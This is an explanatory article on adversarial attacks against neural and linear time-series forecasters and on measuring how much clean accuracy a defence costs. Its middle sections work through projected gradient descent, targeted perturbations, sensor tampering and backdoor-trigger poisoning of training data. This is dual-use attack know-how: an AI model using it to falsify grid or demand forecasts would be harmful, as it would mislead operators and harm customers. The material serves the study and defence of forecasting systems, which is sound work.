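# Defending forecasting models against adversarial inputs without losing accuracy on clean ones

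## Forecasting models and targeted attacks on their inputs

A forecasting model predicts future values of quantities such as electricity demand, wind power, road traffic or air temperature from their recent past. Grid operators use these forecasts to schedule supply, and retailers use them to decide how much stock to buy. Many current models are neural networks, and it is well documented that small, carefully computed changes to a neural network's input can cause large changes in its output. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial input. In forecasting, the attacker alters some recent measurements to make the forecast badly wrong or, often worse, wrong in the way the attacker wanted. Defences exist, but many of them make the model less accurate on unaltered data, which is presumably what a working forecaster receives nearly all the time.

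### The forecaster and its errors

A forecaster is a function $f$ that maps the last $L$ observations of a series, the look-back window, to predictions for the next $H$ time steps, the horizon:

$$(\hat{y}_1,\dots,\hat{y}_H) = f(x_{t-L+1},\dots,x_t).$$

Training a forecasting model sets its parameters so that the average error on past data is small. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, trained one on the hourly electricity use of a single customer. It uses the past 84 hours of data to predict 12 hours ahead, with an average error of 6.53%. Developers pretrain a newer type, called time-series foundation models, on many datasets, and users apply them to new series without further training.

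A point forecaster returns one number per future time step. A probabilistic forecaster returns a distribution over possible values, either as a named distribution such as a Gaussian or as a set of quantiles (the values that the outcome will fall below with probability 10%, 50% and so on). *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) treats probabilistic forecasters as the standard, because people who plan around a forecast usually want to know how uncertain it is.

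Papers on this topic often use three error measures, and lower is better for all of them. Suppose the true values over two time steps are 1.0 and 1.2 and the forecasts are 1.1 and 1.5. The errors are then 0.1 and 0.3.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the misses: (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2.
- Mean squared error (MSE) averages their squares: (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05. Some papers report its square root, RMSE.
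- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole distribution against the single value $y$ that came true. It equals $\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. If the forecast gives even odds to 1.0 and 1.4 and the truth is 1.1, the first term is (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2, two draws differ by 0.2 on average, and the score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, CRPS is just the absolute error.

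The choice between MAE and MSE matters when judging a defence, because MSE gives much more weight to a few very large errors. In the example, the larger miss accounts for 75% of the MAE and 90% of the MSE. For any measure, the clean error is its value on unaltered inputs, and the attacked error is its value on inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated limit.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

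The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the window $x$, so the forecaster receives $x+\delta$. Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to foundation models for forecasting.

The goal is either to spoil the forecast or to steer it. An untargeted attack looks for the permitted perturbation that takes the forecast as far as possible from a reference $y$, which is the true future or the model's original forecast:

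$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is an error measure such as MSE and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. A targeted attack brings the forecast as close as possible to a false one, $y^{*}$, that the attacker has chosen:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^{*}\big).$$

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ only in the sign of the objective and the reference the forecast is compared with, so the same software can run both. An attacker with money at stake will usually care more about the targeted kind. Someone who sells electricity gains from a forecast of high demand tomorrow evening, but not from one that is wildly wrong in a random direction, which an operator might also notice and throw out. The false target is therefore often a modest distortion of the model's own forecast.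 For probabilistic forecasters, Yoon and colleagues define the targeted goal as moving the expected forecast to chosen false values at future time steps the attacker picks. *Fre-CW* (2025) adds a second measure of distance to the target, computed on the cycles that make up the series. Researchers have also attacked the weather model GenCast.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting forecasts. Restricting attackers to queries gives limited protection, because they can change one input slightly, query again, and estimate from the difference how strongly the forecast depends on that input. Anand and Pappas build attacks with no access to the forecaster, using the fact that its output is close to a linear function of its input over small changes. They report at least 33% more error from these attacks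 than from the standard white-box method run with a small step size. This shows that keeping the model secret does not prevent attacks, but the comparison is weak because a small step can leave the white-box method well short of the error it could cause.

The attacker's capability is defined by a perturbation budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, which is the most that any observation may change. Zhang and colleagues also cap the share of observations that the attacker may change, because changing three meter readings out of 128 is a different task from changing all of them. When the attacker may change only some, they let the attack alter the most recent ones, because they found that forecasts depend most on the points nearest the horizon. The actual limit on each change depends on how $\varepsilon$ is scaled. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by the variance of the window and test values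 of $\varepsilon$ up to 1, so on a window with a variance of 1, every reading can move by a full standard deviation, which few people would call imperceptible.

Anand and Pappas drop the limit on perturbation size. Their attacker may change the inputs in any way that does not make an anomaly detector raise more alarms than it does on clean data. They argue that the risk of detection limits attackers in practice. This seems right, but the results then depend on which detector one assumes and how many false alarms its owner will tolerate.

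### A forecaster with two inputs

A very small forecaster shows most of what matters. Let it predict the next value as 1.6 times the latest observation minus 0.7 times the previous one:

$$\hat{y} = 1.6\,x_t - 0.7\,x_{t-1}.$$

A model that forecasts the next value as 1.6 times the latest value minus 0.7 times the previous one predicts 1.6 − 0.63 = 0.97 when those values are 1.0 and 0.9. If an attacker can change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible increase in the forecast comes from raising the latest value by $\varepsilon$, which adds 1.6$\varepsilon$, and lowering the previous one by $\varepsilon$, which adds 0.7$\varepsilon$. The total increase is 2.3$\varepsilon$, so raising the forecast by 0.2 requires $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 / 2.3, or about 0.087. The tampered values are then 1.087 and 0.813, and the forecast is 1.17.

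The same forecaster can be written as $0.9\,x_t + 0.7\,(x_t - x_{t-1})$, which is most of the current level plus a share of the latest change. The attacker fakes a change. Producing the same false rise of 0.2 in the forecast requires moving the latest reading by 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.125 if the attacker can reach only that one, or the previous reading by about 0.286 if they can reach only that one. The attack therefore depends on which readings the attacker controls as well as how far the attacker can move them.

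The attacker can also shift the forecast more as the horizon grows, at least at first. To predict two steps ahead, the forecaster uses its first prediction as an input. The two-step forecast is then $1.86\,x_t - 1.12\,x_{t-1}$, which the attacker can shift by up to 2.98$\varepsilon$.

Linear forecasters, not just neural networks, are exposed to these attacks, and the sum of the absolute values of their weights determines how much. Anand and Pappas use a three-lag process with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 as an example. If a forecaster simply applied those weights, an attack could move its forecast by at most 1.0$\varepsilon$.

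### Projected gradient descent

For the two-lag forecaster, the attacker can calculate the best perturbation directly from the weights. This does not work for a neural network, because the effect of each observation on the forecast depends on the others. But at any given input, the attacker can compute how the distance to the target would change if each observation rose slightly. These sensitivities make up the gradient, which the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses to reduce the distance in small steps.

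The attacker starts from a random perturbation within the budget, computes the forecast, and measures its distance from the false target. The gradient then gives, for each observation, the direction in which to move it to shrink that distance. The attacker moves every observation by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in its direction. Any observation that has now strayed further than $\varepsilon$ from its true value goes back to the edge of the budget, which is the projection in the method's name. Then the cycle repeats from the new point. In symbols, for a targeted attack,

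$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta^{k}),\,y^{*}\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ stands for the projection, and an untargeted attack has a plus sign and its own reference. Zhang and colleagues run 300 such steps.

Suppose an attacker wants the two-lag forecaster to predict 1.17, with a budget of 0.09 and steps of 0.03, starting for simplicity from no perturbation. The first step raises the latest reading by 0.03 and lowers the previous one by 0.03, which moves the forecast from 0.97 to 1.039. The second step moves it to 1.108 and the third to 1.177, just past the target. The attacker then keeps the best result so far or shrinks the step. With a budget of only 0.05, the second step would exceed the limit, so the projection reduces both changes to 0.05 and the forecast stays at 1.085.

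PGD developed from two simpler attacks, which *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) describes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and clips the perturbation to the budget after each one. PGD adds a random start to BIM. An untargeted attack that maximizes squared distance from the model's original forecast needs the random start, because with no perturbation both the distance and its gradient are zero, and the attack would never move.

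PGD can also fail against a model that is not robust. In 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the error of the foundation model TimesFM by a factor of up to about 50 but barely changed TimeMoE's error on some datasets. Yet a black-box random search did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets. This is probably because TimeMoE routes each input through a few of its many internal sub-networks, which distorts the gradient, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest. Low error under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is safe from attack.

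### How forecasting differs from image classification

Most of what researchers know about adversarial inputs comes from image classifiers, and some of it does not carry over.

A classifier returns a label, so a tester can count the wrong labels, and a perturbation too small to change the label does no harm. A forecast is a continuous quantity, and almost any change to the inputs of the two-lag forecaster moves its output a little, so somebody has to decide how large a shift counts as a successful attack. For electricity forecasting, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ties success to the operator's tolerance. The attacker wants deviations large enough to leave the band within which the grid operates normally.

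A person can check the label on a photograph at once, but nobody can check a forecast of tomorrow evening's demand until tomorrow evening, after the utility has bought its power. Shi and colleagues therefore design for a defender who has no true future values when forecasting. Even the later check may fail if the attacker controls the meter that records the true value. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the future values either and so uses the model's original forecast as the reference. An untargeted attack that moves the forecast away from its original value will therefore sometimes move it closer to the true value.

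Unlike separate photographs, forecasting windows overlap, so a reading that enters an 84-hour window stays there for 84 successive hourly forecasts. Su and colleagues point out that earlier attacks computed a separate perturbation for each window, and so could give the same reading different false values in successive windows. An attacker could not do this to a real meter because its past readings are already on record.

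To make the two-lag forecaster predict a false rise, an attacker needs the latest reading to be too high. One step later, that reading has become the previous one, which the attacker would like to be too low but can no longer change. To keep every successive forecast 0.2 too high indefinitely, the attacker ends up raising all readings by the same amount. This raises the forecast by only 0.9 times that amount, so the budget has to be about 0.222, roughly two and a half times the 0.087 needed for a single false forecast.

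Su and colleagues require one perturbation per timestamp and still report large accuracy losses on four forecasting models. But their method adds up gradients from all the windows that contain a reading, including some with later readings that don't exist yet when an attacker has to act. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who works live with only recent data. They report that tampering with fewer than 10% of time steps increased error by up to 2.42 times, though they count error only at the attacked steps.

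Finally, a forecaster's inputs come from sensors and data feeds, which outsiders can sometimes reach. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls or impersonates some of the smart meters on a network but never touches the forecasting system. A recent case in Paris shows how exposed a sensor can be. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle Airport jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes on April 15, 2026, after a similar spike on April 6. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature, and one trader made more than $21,000. The French forecasting office filed a complaint for tampering, and the police opened an investigation, according to Allyn (2026), in *French police probe suspected weather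 device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*. The suspected tampering is unproven, its apparent aim was to win a bet, and no forecasting model was involved. Still, anyone who can tamper with a thermometer can alter the inputs of a model that uses its readings.

### The price of a defence

The obvious defence is to retrain the forecaster to be less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, but this often increases its error on clean inputs. Summarizing earlier work on energy forecasting, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write that defences often trade robustness against accuracy and computation. Zhang and colleagues call the balance between robustness and accuracy a key open challenge. Some operators cannot retrain their models. Shi and colleagues, for example, assume a defender who uses a pretrained model and is not allowed to change its parameters.

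Because attacks are rare, it is hard to justify a defence that reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose an attacker alters one window in 10,000 (an invented figure, since successful attacks may go unnoticed). A defence that adds 0.01 to the error on every clean window would have to cut the error on the attacked one by about 100 to break even on average. Average error understates the case for defending, because a utility can cope with thousands of slightly worse forecasts more easily than with one false forecast that leads it to cut off customers. But to weigh those against each other, an operator has to estimate how often attacks happen and how much harm one would do, and will probably know neither. The operator would not need these estimates if the defence added no error on clean windows.

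## What it means to keep accuracy on clean inputs

The clean cost of a defence is the rise in clean error that it causes, compared with the same forecaster left undefended and tuned equally well. If $f_0$ is the undefended forecaster, $f_d$ the defended one and $\ell$ the error measure, then

$$C=\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_d(x),y\big)-\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_0(x),y\big).$$

Both averages are over the same untampered windows $x$ with their true futures $y$, and over the random seeds that set chance elements of training, such as a model's starting weights. A defence that raises the MAE from 1.00 to 1.03 increases clean error by 0.03, or 3%. Defences that only screen the forecaster's inputs can also increase clean error, because a false alarm can replace a good forecast with a worse one.

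A defence can score zero on this formula and still do damage, and it can score below zero without having improved anything.

### What one average can hide

Comparing a defended forecaster with a weak baseline understates how much clean accuracy the defence loses. Anand and Pappas trained their forecasters further on attacked inputs and reported the clean error before and after. On a river-flow series, the clean MAE fell from 10.62 to 7.35, or 31%. Adversarial training could conceivably help that much, but it seems more likely that the original forecaster was undertrained and would have improved with any further training. One could test this by training the undefended forecaster on clean data for the same number of extra steps and using the result as the baseline.

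Settings matter as well as training time. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) found that the forecaster Crossformer clearly beat TimeMixer with a look-back window of 96 steps but lost to it with a window of 336. A defended model may work best with a different window from the undefended one, so developers need to tune the window separately for each. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato and colleagues, 2026) trained about 5,000 networks to tune eight models on 14 datasets, and found that slight changes to the set-up could overturn claims of progress. Developers who tune their defence carefully but copy the baseline's settings from an older paper will probably understate how much accuracy the defence loses on clean inputs.

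Averaging over datasets can hide a loss of accuracy on one of them. In the tests by Anand and Pappas, clean error fell by 31% on river flow and by 3.4% on daily births in the United States, but rose by 5.6% on San Francisco traffic. The average change is a fall of 9.5%, which hides the loss on traffic. Averaging the raw errors would hide it even more, because the traffic errors are around 0.01 and the births errors around 380, so traffic would barely affect the result. Researchers can also choose datasets that favor their model. According to *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), a careful choice of four popular datasets could make 46% of the models tested look like the best one.

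The mean error can also hold steady while the forecasts that matter most get worse. Suppose a forecaster has an error of 1.0 in ordinary hours and 2.0 in the 5% of hours when demand peaks, for an average of 1.05. A defence that lowers the ordinary error to 0.95 and raises the peak error to 2.95 leaves the average at 1.05. This is a realistic worry because a forecaster that reacts less to sudden changes in its input is harder to fool but also slower to follow a real surge. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) compared three forecasts of sea temperature and sea level, and found that errors on the highest and lowest tenths of values were generally larger than the full-sample error. The three forecasts were also closer to each other on warm extremes than on cold ones, so a test should report errors for the two tails separately.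 It should also report the error in ordinary hours, since a forecaster that always predicts high demand will do well on the peaks.

A defence may leave a probabilistic model's central forecast accurate but make its stated uncertainty wrong. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has the right centre. The table shows the effect of a defence that doubles or halves the forecast's spread.

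| Forecast's standard deviation | MAE of the median | CRPS | Share of outcomes inside the "80%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 2 (too wide) | 0.80 | 0.66 | 99% |
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 48% |

The MAE does not change, and CRPS rises by only 8% in the last row, even though the interval there misses more than half of the outcomes. An operator who sizes reserves by that interval would run short far more often than planned, so a claim of no accuracy loss should cover the intervals too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested time-series foundation models, found that overconfident models tended to be even more overconfident at the 10% and 90% quantiles.

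### How to show that a defence costs nothing

No experiment can show that the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is exactly zero, so a claim of "no loss" has to state how much loss is tolerable. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends fixing this margin before running the experiment and then computing a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The claim holds if the whole interval for the loss is below the margin. With a margin of 1%, an interval from −0.4% to 0.8% supports the claim, but one from −0.6% to 1.5% does not, although it also includes zero.

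The margin should depend on how much accuracy the operator can tolerate losing. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, used a margin of two percentage points because its 2,000 test items were too few to detect smaller differences, and it advised users with more at stake to choose a smaller margin. If no one sets the margin in advance, ordinary equivalence tests no longer guarantee their stated error rates, though *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods for that case.

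Papers often make the much weaker claim instead that the difference was "not statistically significant". *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared neural networks for forecasting the S&P 500 share index with the rule that tomorrow's value equals today's. The rule had the lower squared error over 966 trading days, but the difference was not significant. The paper rightly does not call the two equally accurate, and attributes the result to a test set too small to separate them. A small, noisy experiment will nearly always find no significant loss, so accepting that finding as proof that accuracy was kept rewards bad experiments.

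Pairing the forecasts removes much of the noise. Both forecasters predict the same windows, and the analysis uses the difference in their errors on each window, $d_t=\ell(f_d(x_t),y_t)-\ell(f_0(x_t),y_t)$. Hard days raise both errors, so the increases largely cancel in the difference.

Differences between training runs do not cancel as easily. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) trained the same forecaster with five seeds. On ETTh1, a standard dataset of electricity transformer readings, its MSE at 720 steps ahead averaged 0.468 with a standard deviation of 0.013, or 2.8%. If defended and undefended models each vary this much independently, the difference between one pair of runs has a standard deviation of 3.9%, and ten pairs give a 95% interval of about ±2.8%. That interval is too wide to show that the defense raises error by less than 1%, even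 if the estimated increase is zero. Showing that would take about 60 pairs. Krishnamachari's practical minimum of ten seeds is therefore not always enough, although on the Weather dataset the standard deviation was at most 0.001 and fewer runs would do. An operator choosing between two models that already exist can compare them directly, without accounting for variation between seeds.

The test also has to cover enough of the calendar. In a rolling test, the model forecasts from a series of successive dates, using only data from before each one. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) used 48 such dates, seven days apart, and forecast the next 30 days for 38 houses each time. This gives 54,720 forecasts per model, but far fewer independent ones, because each 30-day period overlaps with the next four and the houses share the same weather. Every starting date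 was a Sunday, so the next-day scores cover only Mondays. Future data can also leak into the forecasts, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists smoothing among the steps that can cause this. Some defences smooth the input, and one that used later values to do so would appear to lose no accuracy on clean inputs.

Errors close together in time tend to resemble each other, which makes a long test less informative than it looks. If the correlation between successive hourly differences is 0.9 and fades geometrically, a year of 8,760 differences carries about as much information on the mean as 460 independent ones. The usual remedy is the Diebold–Mariano test, which *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives as

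$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\big(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\hat\gamma_k\big)/n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference over $n$ forecasts and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. To test a tolerated margin $\Delta$ instead of equality, one replaces $\bar d$ with $\bar d-\Delta$ and looks for a clearly negative result. The sum stops at $H-1$ because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains, the errors of an ideal forecast made $H$ steps ahead show no dependence beyond that. Real forecasters are not ideal. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test loses power as the correlation grows, and that past a certain point it rejects equality even when equality is true. A safer course with strongly correlated errors is to resample whole blocks of time that are longer than the correlation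 lasts, as Krishnamachari advises.

Even a well-run test of the mean difference in error can miss an intermittent loss of accuracy. If a defence adds error every winter and removes the same amount every summer, the average difference is zero. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) describes a "fluctuation test" for this problem, which compares the forecasts over shorter stretches of the test period.

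### When a defence pays for itself

If a defence does have a clean cost, it may still be worth having. Suppose clean error rises from 1.00 to 1.03 and attacked error falls from 3.0 to 1.5. With a share $p$ of forecasts under attack, the defence adds 0.03 to each of the others and saves 1.5 on each attacked one. It breaks even when $0.03(1-p)=1.5p$, which gives $p$ = 0.03/1.53, or about 2%. For a clean cost $C$ and a saving under attack $G$, the break-even share is

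$$p^{*}=\frac{C}{C+G}.$$

A defence may lower average error only if attacks are frequent. On the San Francisco traffic data, Anand and Pappas's fine-tuning raised clean MAE by 0.00068 and lowered attacked MAE by 0.00373, from 0.06922 to 0.06549. It therefore breaks even when about 15% of forecasts are attacked. This break-even share also depends heavily on the strength of the attack. In one set of tests by Su and colleagues, standard attacks such as FGSM and PGD, built on one model and used on others, raised the average MSE by only about 5 to 6%. If an attack raises error from 1.00 to 1.06, a defence that holds error at 1.03 on both clean and attacked inputs lowers average error only when more than half of all forecasts are attacked.

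The same calculation gives the largest increase in clean error that an operator should tolerate. If the operator expects attacks on 0.1% of forecasts and the defence reduces the error by 1.5 on each attacked forecast, that limit is 0.0015, or 0.15% of the original error. Given the variation between seeds on ETTh1, confirming such a small increase would take more than 2,500 pairs of training runs. When attacks are this rare, only the greater harm done by a false forecast can justify a defence that measurably increases clean error.

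If each unit of error avoided under attack matters 100 times as much as a unit added on clean inputs, the break-even share in the first example falls from 2% to about 0.02%, or one forecast in 5,000. The factor of 100 is invented, and the break-even share is roughly inversely proportional to it, so an operator has to estimate the factor from the actual costs of shortages and spare capacity.

Attackers also choose when to attack. The attack designed by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues concentrates on the time steps where it does most damage. A tiny share of attacked forecasts could therefore include the worst hours of the year, and the average attacked error over random windows would understate the harm. If the defence also loses clean accuracy mainly at peaks, that loss needs a higher weight too. The share $p$ can also change, because attackers may give up against a good defence or try more often.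 The break-even share can rule out defences that lose a lot of clean accuracy for a small benefit, but it can't decide close cases.

### Noise, faults, changed conditions and poisoned data

Papers also use "robust" for several other properties, and a forecaster can have any of them without resisting adversarial inputs. Robustness to random noise is the easiest to confuse with robustness to attack. If the two-lag forecaster's two readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$, the forecast moves by a standard deviation of about 1.75$\varepsilon$, while an attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can move it by 2.3$\varepsilon$. The gap widens as the window gets longer. For a linear forecaster with 84 equal weights, an attacker can move the forecast about nine times as far as typical noise does, because random errors mostly cancel while the attacker's changes all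 move the forecast in the same direction.

Outliers are large, isolated errors, such as a meter reading of 10 among readings near 1. A cap on each reading removes such an outlier but would not remove the small changes made in the attack on the two-lag forecaster.

*TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on inputs with structural faults and found a correlation of −0.544 between their ranks for clean accuracy and for robustness. The third most accurate model on clean data, iTransformer, came last for robustness. These results don't establish that robustness always reduces accuracy, because the robustness ranking uses the percentage rise in error, which penalizes models that start from a low error. The study also compares different architectures, so it doesn't measure how much clean accuracy any one of them would lose if it were defended.

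A forecaster should follow new readings when conditions really change, such as when demand jumps, but ignore them when an attacker has faked the change. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues that current benchmarks mostly reward low average error on data similar to the training data. A defence that makes a forecaster too slow to adapt could lose no accuracy on such a benchmark, so the clean test period should include some real changes.

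Poisoning happens during training. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that overwrite parts of the training data with a trigger pattern followed by a chosen target pattern. The forecaster then works normally until the trigger appears in its input, when it predicts the target. The paper's defence, TimeGuard, trains each variable only on windows that look trustworthy. It starts with windows that meet two conditions. A second model must be able to reconstruct them backwards in time, because the planted rule runs only forwards. They must also differ from their neighbours, because poisoned windows resemble one another. This pool of windows then grows to at most half of the data.

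Training on half of the data could well reduce accuracy when none of it is poisoned, and Nguyen and colleagues measured this. On PEMS03, a traffic dataset, the average MAE of three forecasters without poisoning was 17.577 with ordinary training, 17.899 with TimeGuard (+1.8%) and 18.993 with PDB, a rival defence (+8.1%). This comparison is useful because defenders seldom know whether their training data are clean, and it shows how much accuracy they would lose by using each defence on clean data.

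Nguyen and colleagues also report the result for each forecaster, which is more informative than the average. TimeGuard raised the error of FEDformer by 6.5% and of SimpleTM by 2.4%, and lowered that of TimesNet by 2.2%. They write that the loss is at most 3.5%, which is inconsistent with the 6.5% for FEDformer, and in the paper's lay summary they describe normal performance as "nearly unchanged". They don't report the spread across random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

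They also warn of "false wins", where a defence seems to stop the attacker's pattern only because the model has become worse at forecasting everything. To account for this, they propose a score from 0 to 1 that rewards protection and subtracts for lost accuracy on clean inputs, but a combined score can hide that loss. On ETTm1, another set of electricity transformer readings, TimeGuard raised MAE on clean inputs by 8% when the training data contained a simple fixed trigger, yet still scored 0.881.

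TimeGuard did little against changed conditions. When Nguyen and colleagues scaled up the PEMS03 test data by 20%, clean MAE rose from 18.4 in both cases to 23.6 without the defence and 23.3 with it. Most of both increases follows from the larger values alone. Removing poisoned windows also does not limit how strongly a forecaster reacts to its latest readings, and an attacker using PGD exploits that reaction.

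## Why robustness can cost accuracy, and when it need not

The argument for an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and accuracy is that, to predict well, a forecasting model has to give large weights to its most informative inputs, which are usually the latest readings. Large weights let a small change in those inputs move the forecast a long way. A defence that limits this movement therefore has to shrink useful weights, which makes the forecasts worse when nobody is attacking.

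Every step of this argument can fail. A model trained on limited data also gives weight to inputs that matched the outcome only by chance, and removing that weight improves its forecasts on clean data. A large weight on an input the attacker can't change, such as the hour of the day, does no harm. Limiting how far the forecast can move reduces accuracy only if the suppressed changes occur in real data and help predict the future. Some of a trained model's sensitivity is to combinations of readings that never occur in clean data, and removing that sensitivity doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data.

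A nonlinear forecaster might respond to ordinary changes and ignore unusual ones, but an attacker's small changes can look ordinary. If the best forecast rises by 0.9 when the latest reading rises by 1, it must rise at a rate of at least 0.9 somewhere between the two readings, whatever the shape of the function.

### The linear case

For a linear forecaster with weights $w$, let $r$ be the residual, the true value minus the clean forecast. An attack $\delta$ changes the error from $r$ to $r - w\cdot\delta$. If each reading can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker can shift the forecast by anything up to $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ in either direction, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst attack pushes the forecast further from the truth, so the size of the error becomes $|r|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Squaring and averaging gives

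$$\mathbb{E}\big(|r|+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)^2=\mathbb{E}\,r^2+2\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\,\mathbb{E}|r|+\varepsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_1^2.$$

The term $\mathbb{E}\,r^2$ is the clean error, and the rest is the damage from the attack, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove a general version that covers other kinds of budget. For example, if the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the Euclidean length of the weight vector, $\lVert w\rVert_2$, replaces $\lVert w\rVert_1$.

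Suppose a series has variance 1, and each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.19. A forecaster that multiplies the last value by a weight $w$ has an expected squared error of $0.19+(0.9-w)^2$ on clean inputs. Its residuals are Gaussian, so the mean absolute residual $\mathbb{E}|r|$ is their standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. The table gives results for a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

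| Weight | Clean error | Change | Worst-case error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.190 | – | 0.706 | – |
| 0.85 | 0.193 | +1.3% | 0.671 | −4.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.200 | +5.3% | 0.645 | −8.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.230 | +21% | 0.620 | −12% |
| 0.66 | 0.248 | +30% | 0.619 | −12% |
| 0.50 | 0.350 | +84% | 0.649 | −8% |

No amount of data would remove this trade-off, because 0.9 is the true weight. Clean error is at its minimum there, so lowering the weight slightly hardly changes it, while worst-case error starts to fall at once. Accepting a 1% increase in clean error reduces worst-case error by 4.4%. Below a weight of about 0.66, both errors get worse.

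None of these forecasters is safe, since even the lowest worst-case error among them is more than three times the clean error of the undefended one. By the break-even formula, the weight of 0.85 lowers average error if the attacker tampers with at least 7% of forecasts, while the weight of 0.70 does so only if the attacker tampers with at least 32%.

The right amount of shrinkage depends on the attacker's budget. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, a weight of 0.70 is worse than 0.90 even under attack (0.288 against 0.261), so a defender who prepares for too strong an attacker can lose accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues derive the budget above which adversarial training sets every weight to zero. In this example it is about 1.13, a little more than one standard deviation of the series. At $\varepsilon$ = 1, the best worst-case error is 0.98, barely better than the 1.00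 from ignoring the input. Some published attacks on forecasters use budgets close to this, and no linear defence of this series could do much against them.

The worst-case formula also assumes that the attacker knows the true future, and so knows whether the forecast is already too high or too low. A targeted attacker who always wants a higher forecast doesn't need to know this. For that attacker, the middle term of the formula averages to zero, and lowering the weight from 0.90 to 0.70 reduces the attacked error by 10%, from 0.393 to 0.353. The more relevant figure here is probably the budget needed to produce a given false forecast, which rises by only 29%, while clean error rises by 21%.

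Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, show that the same trade-off exists with many inputs. Assuming independent Gaussian inputs and attacks of limited Euclidean size, they calculate the lowest attacked error that a linear forecaster can reach at each level of clean error, even with unlimited data and computing power. Every forecaster that reaches this limit uses the true weights multiplied by a single factor. Adversarial training approaches the limit as the data grow, and no method of training a linear forecaster can beat it in this setting.

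This result applies to forecasting more directly than most of the theory because it concerns a continuous, noisy outcome. However, it assumes that inputs are independent, and successive readings of load or temperature are strongly correlated. With correlated inputs, shrinking all the weights by the same factor is no longer the best response, and shrinking some weights may reduce accuracy much less than shrinking others.

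### When the cost shrinks or disappears

Scarce data is the best understood case in which adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues found that with fewer training examples than weights, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget lowered clean error. With ten examples per weight, this benefit almost disappeared, and larger budgets quickly raised clean error. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training also improved the clean accuracy of neural networks that classify images when training images were few, but reduced it when they were plentiful. The pattern was clearest on handwritten digits.

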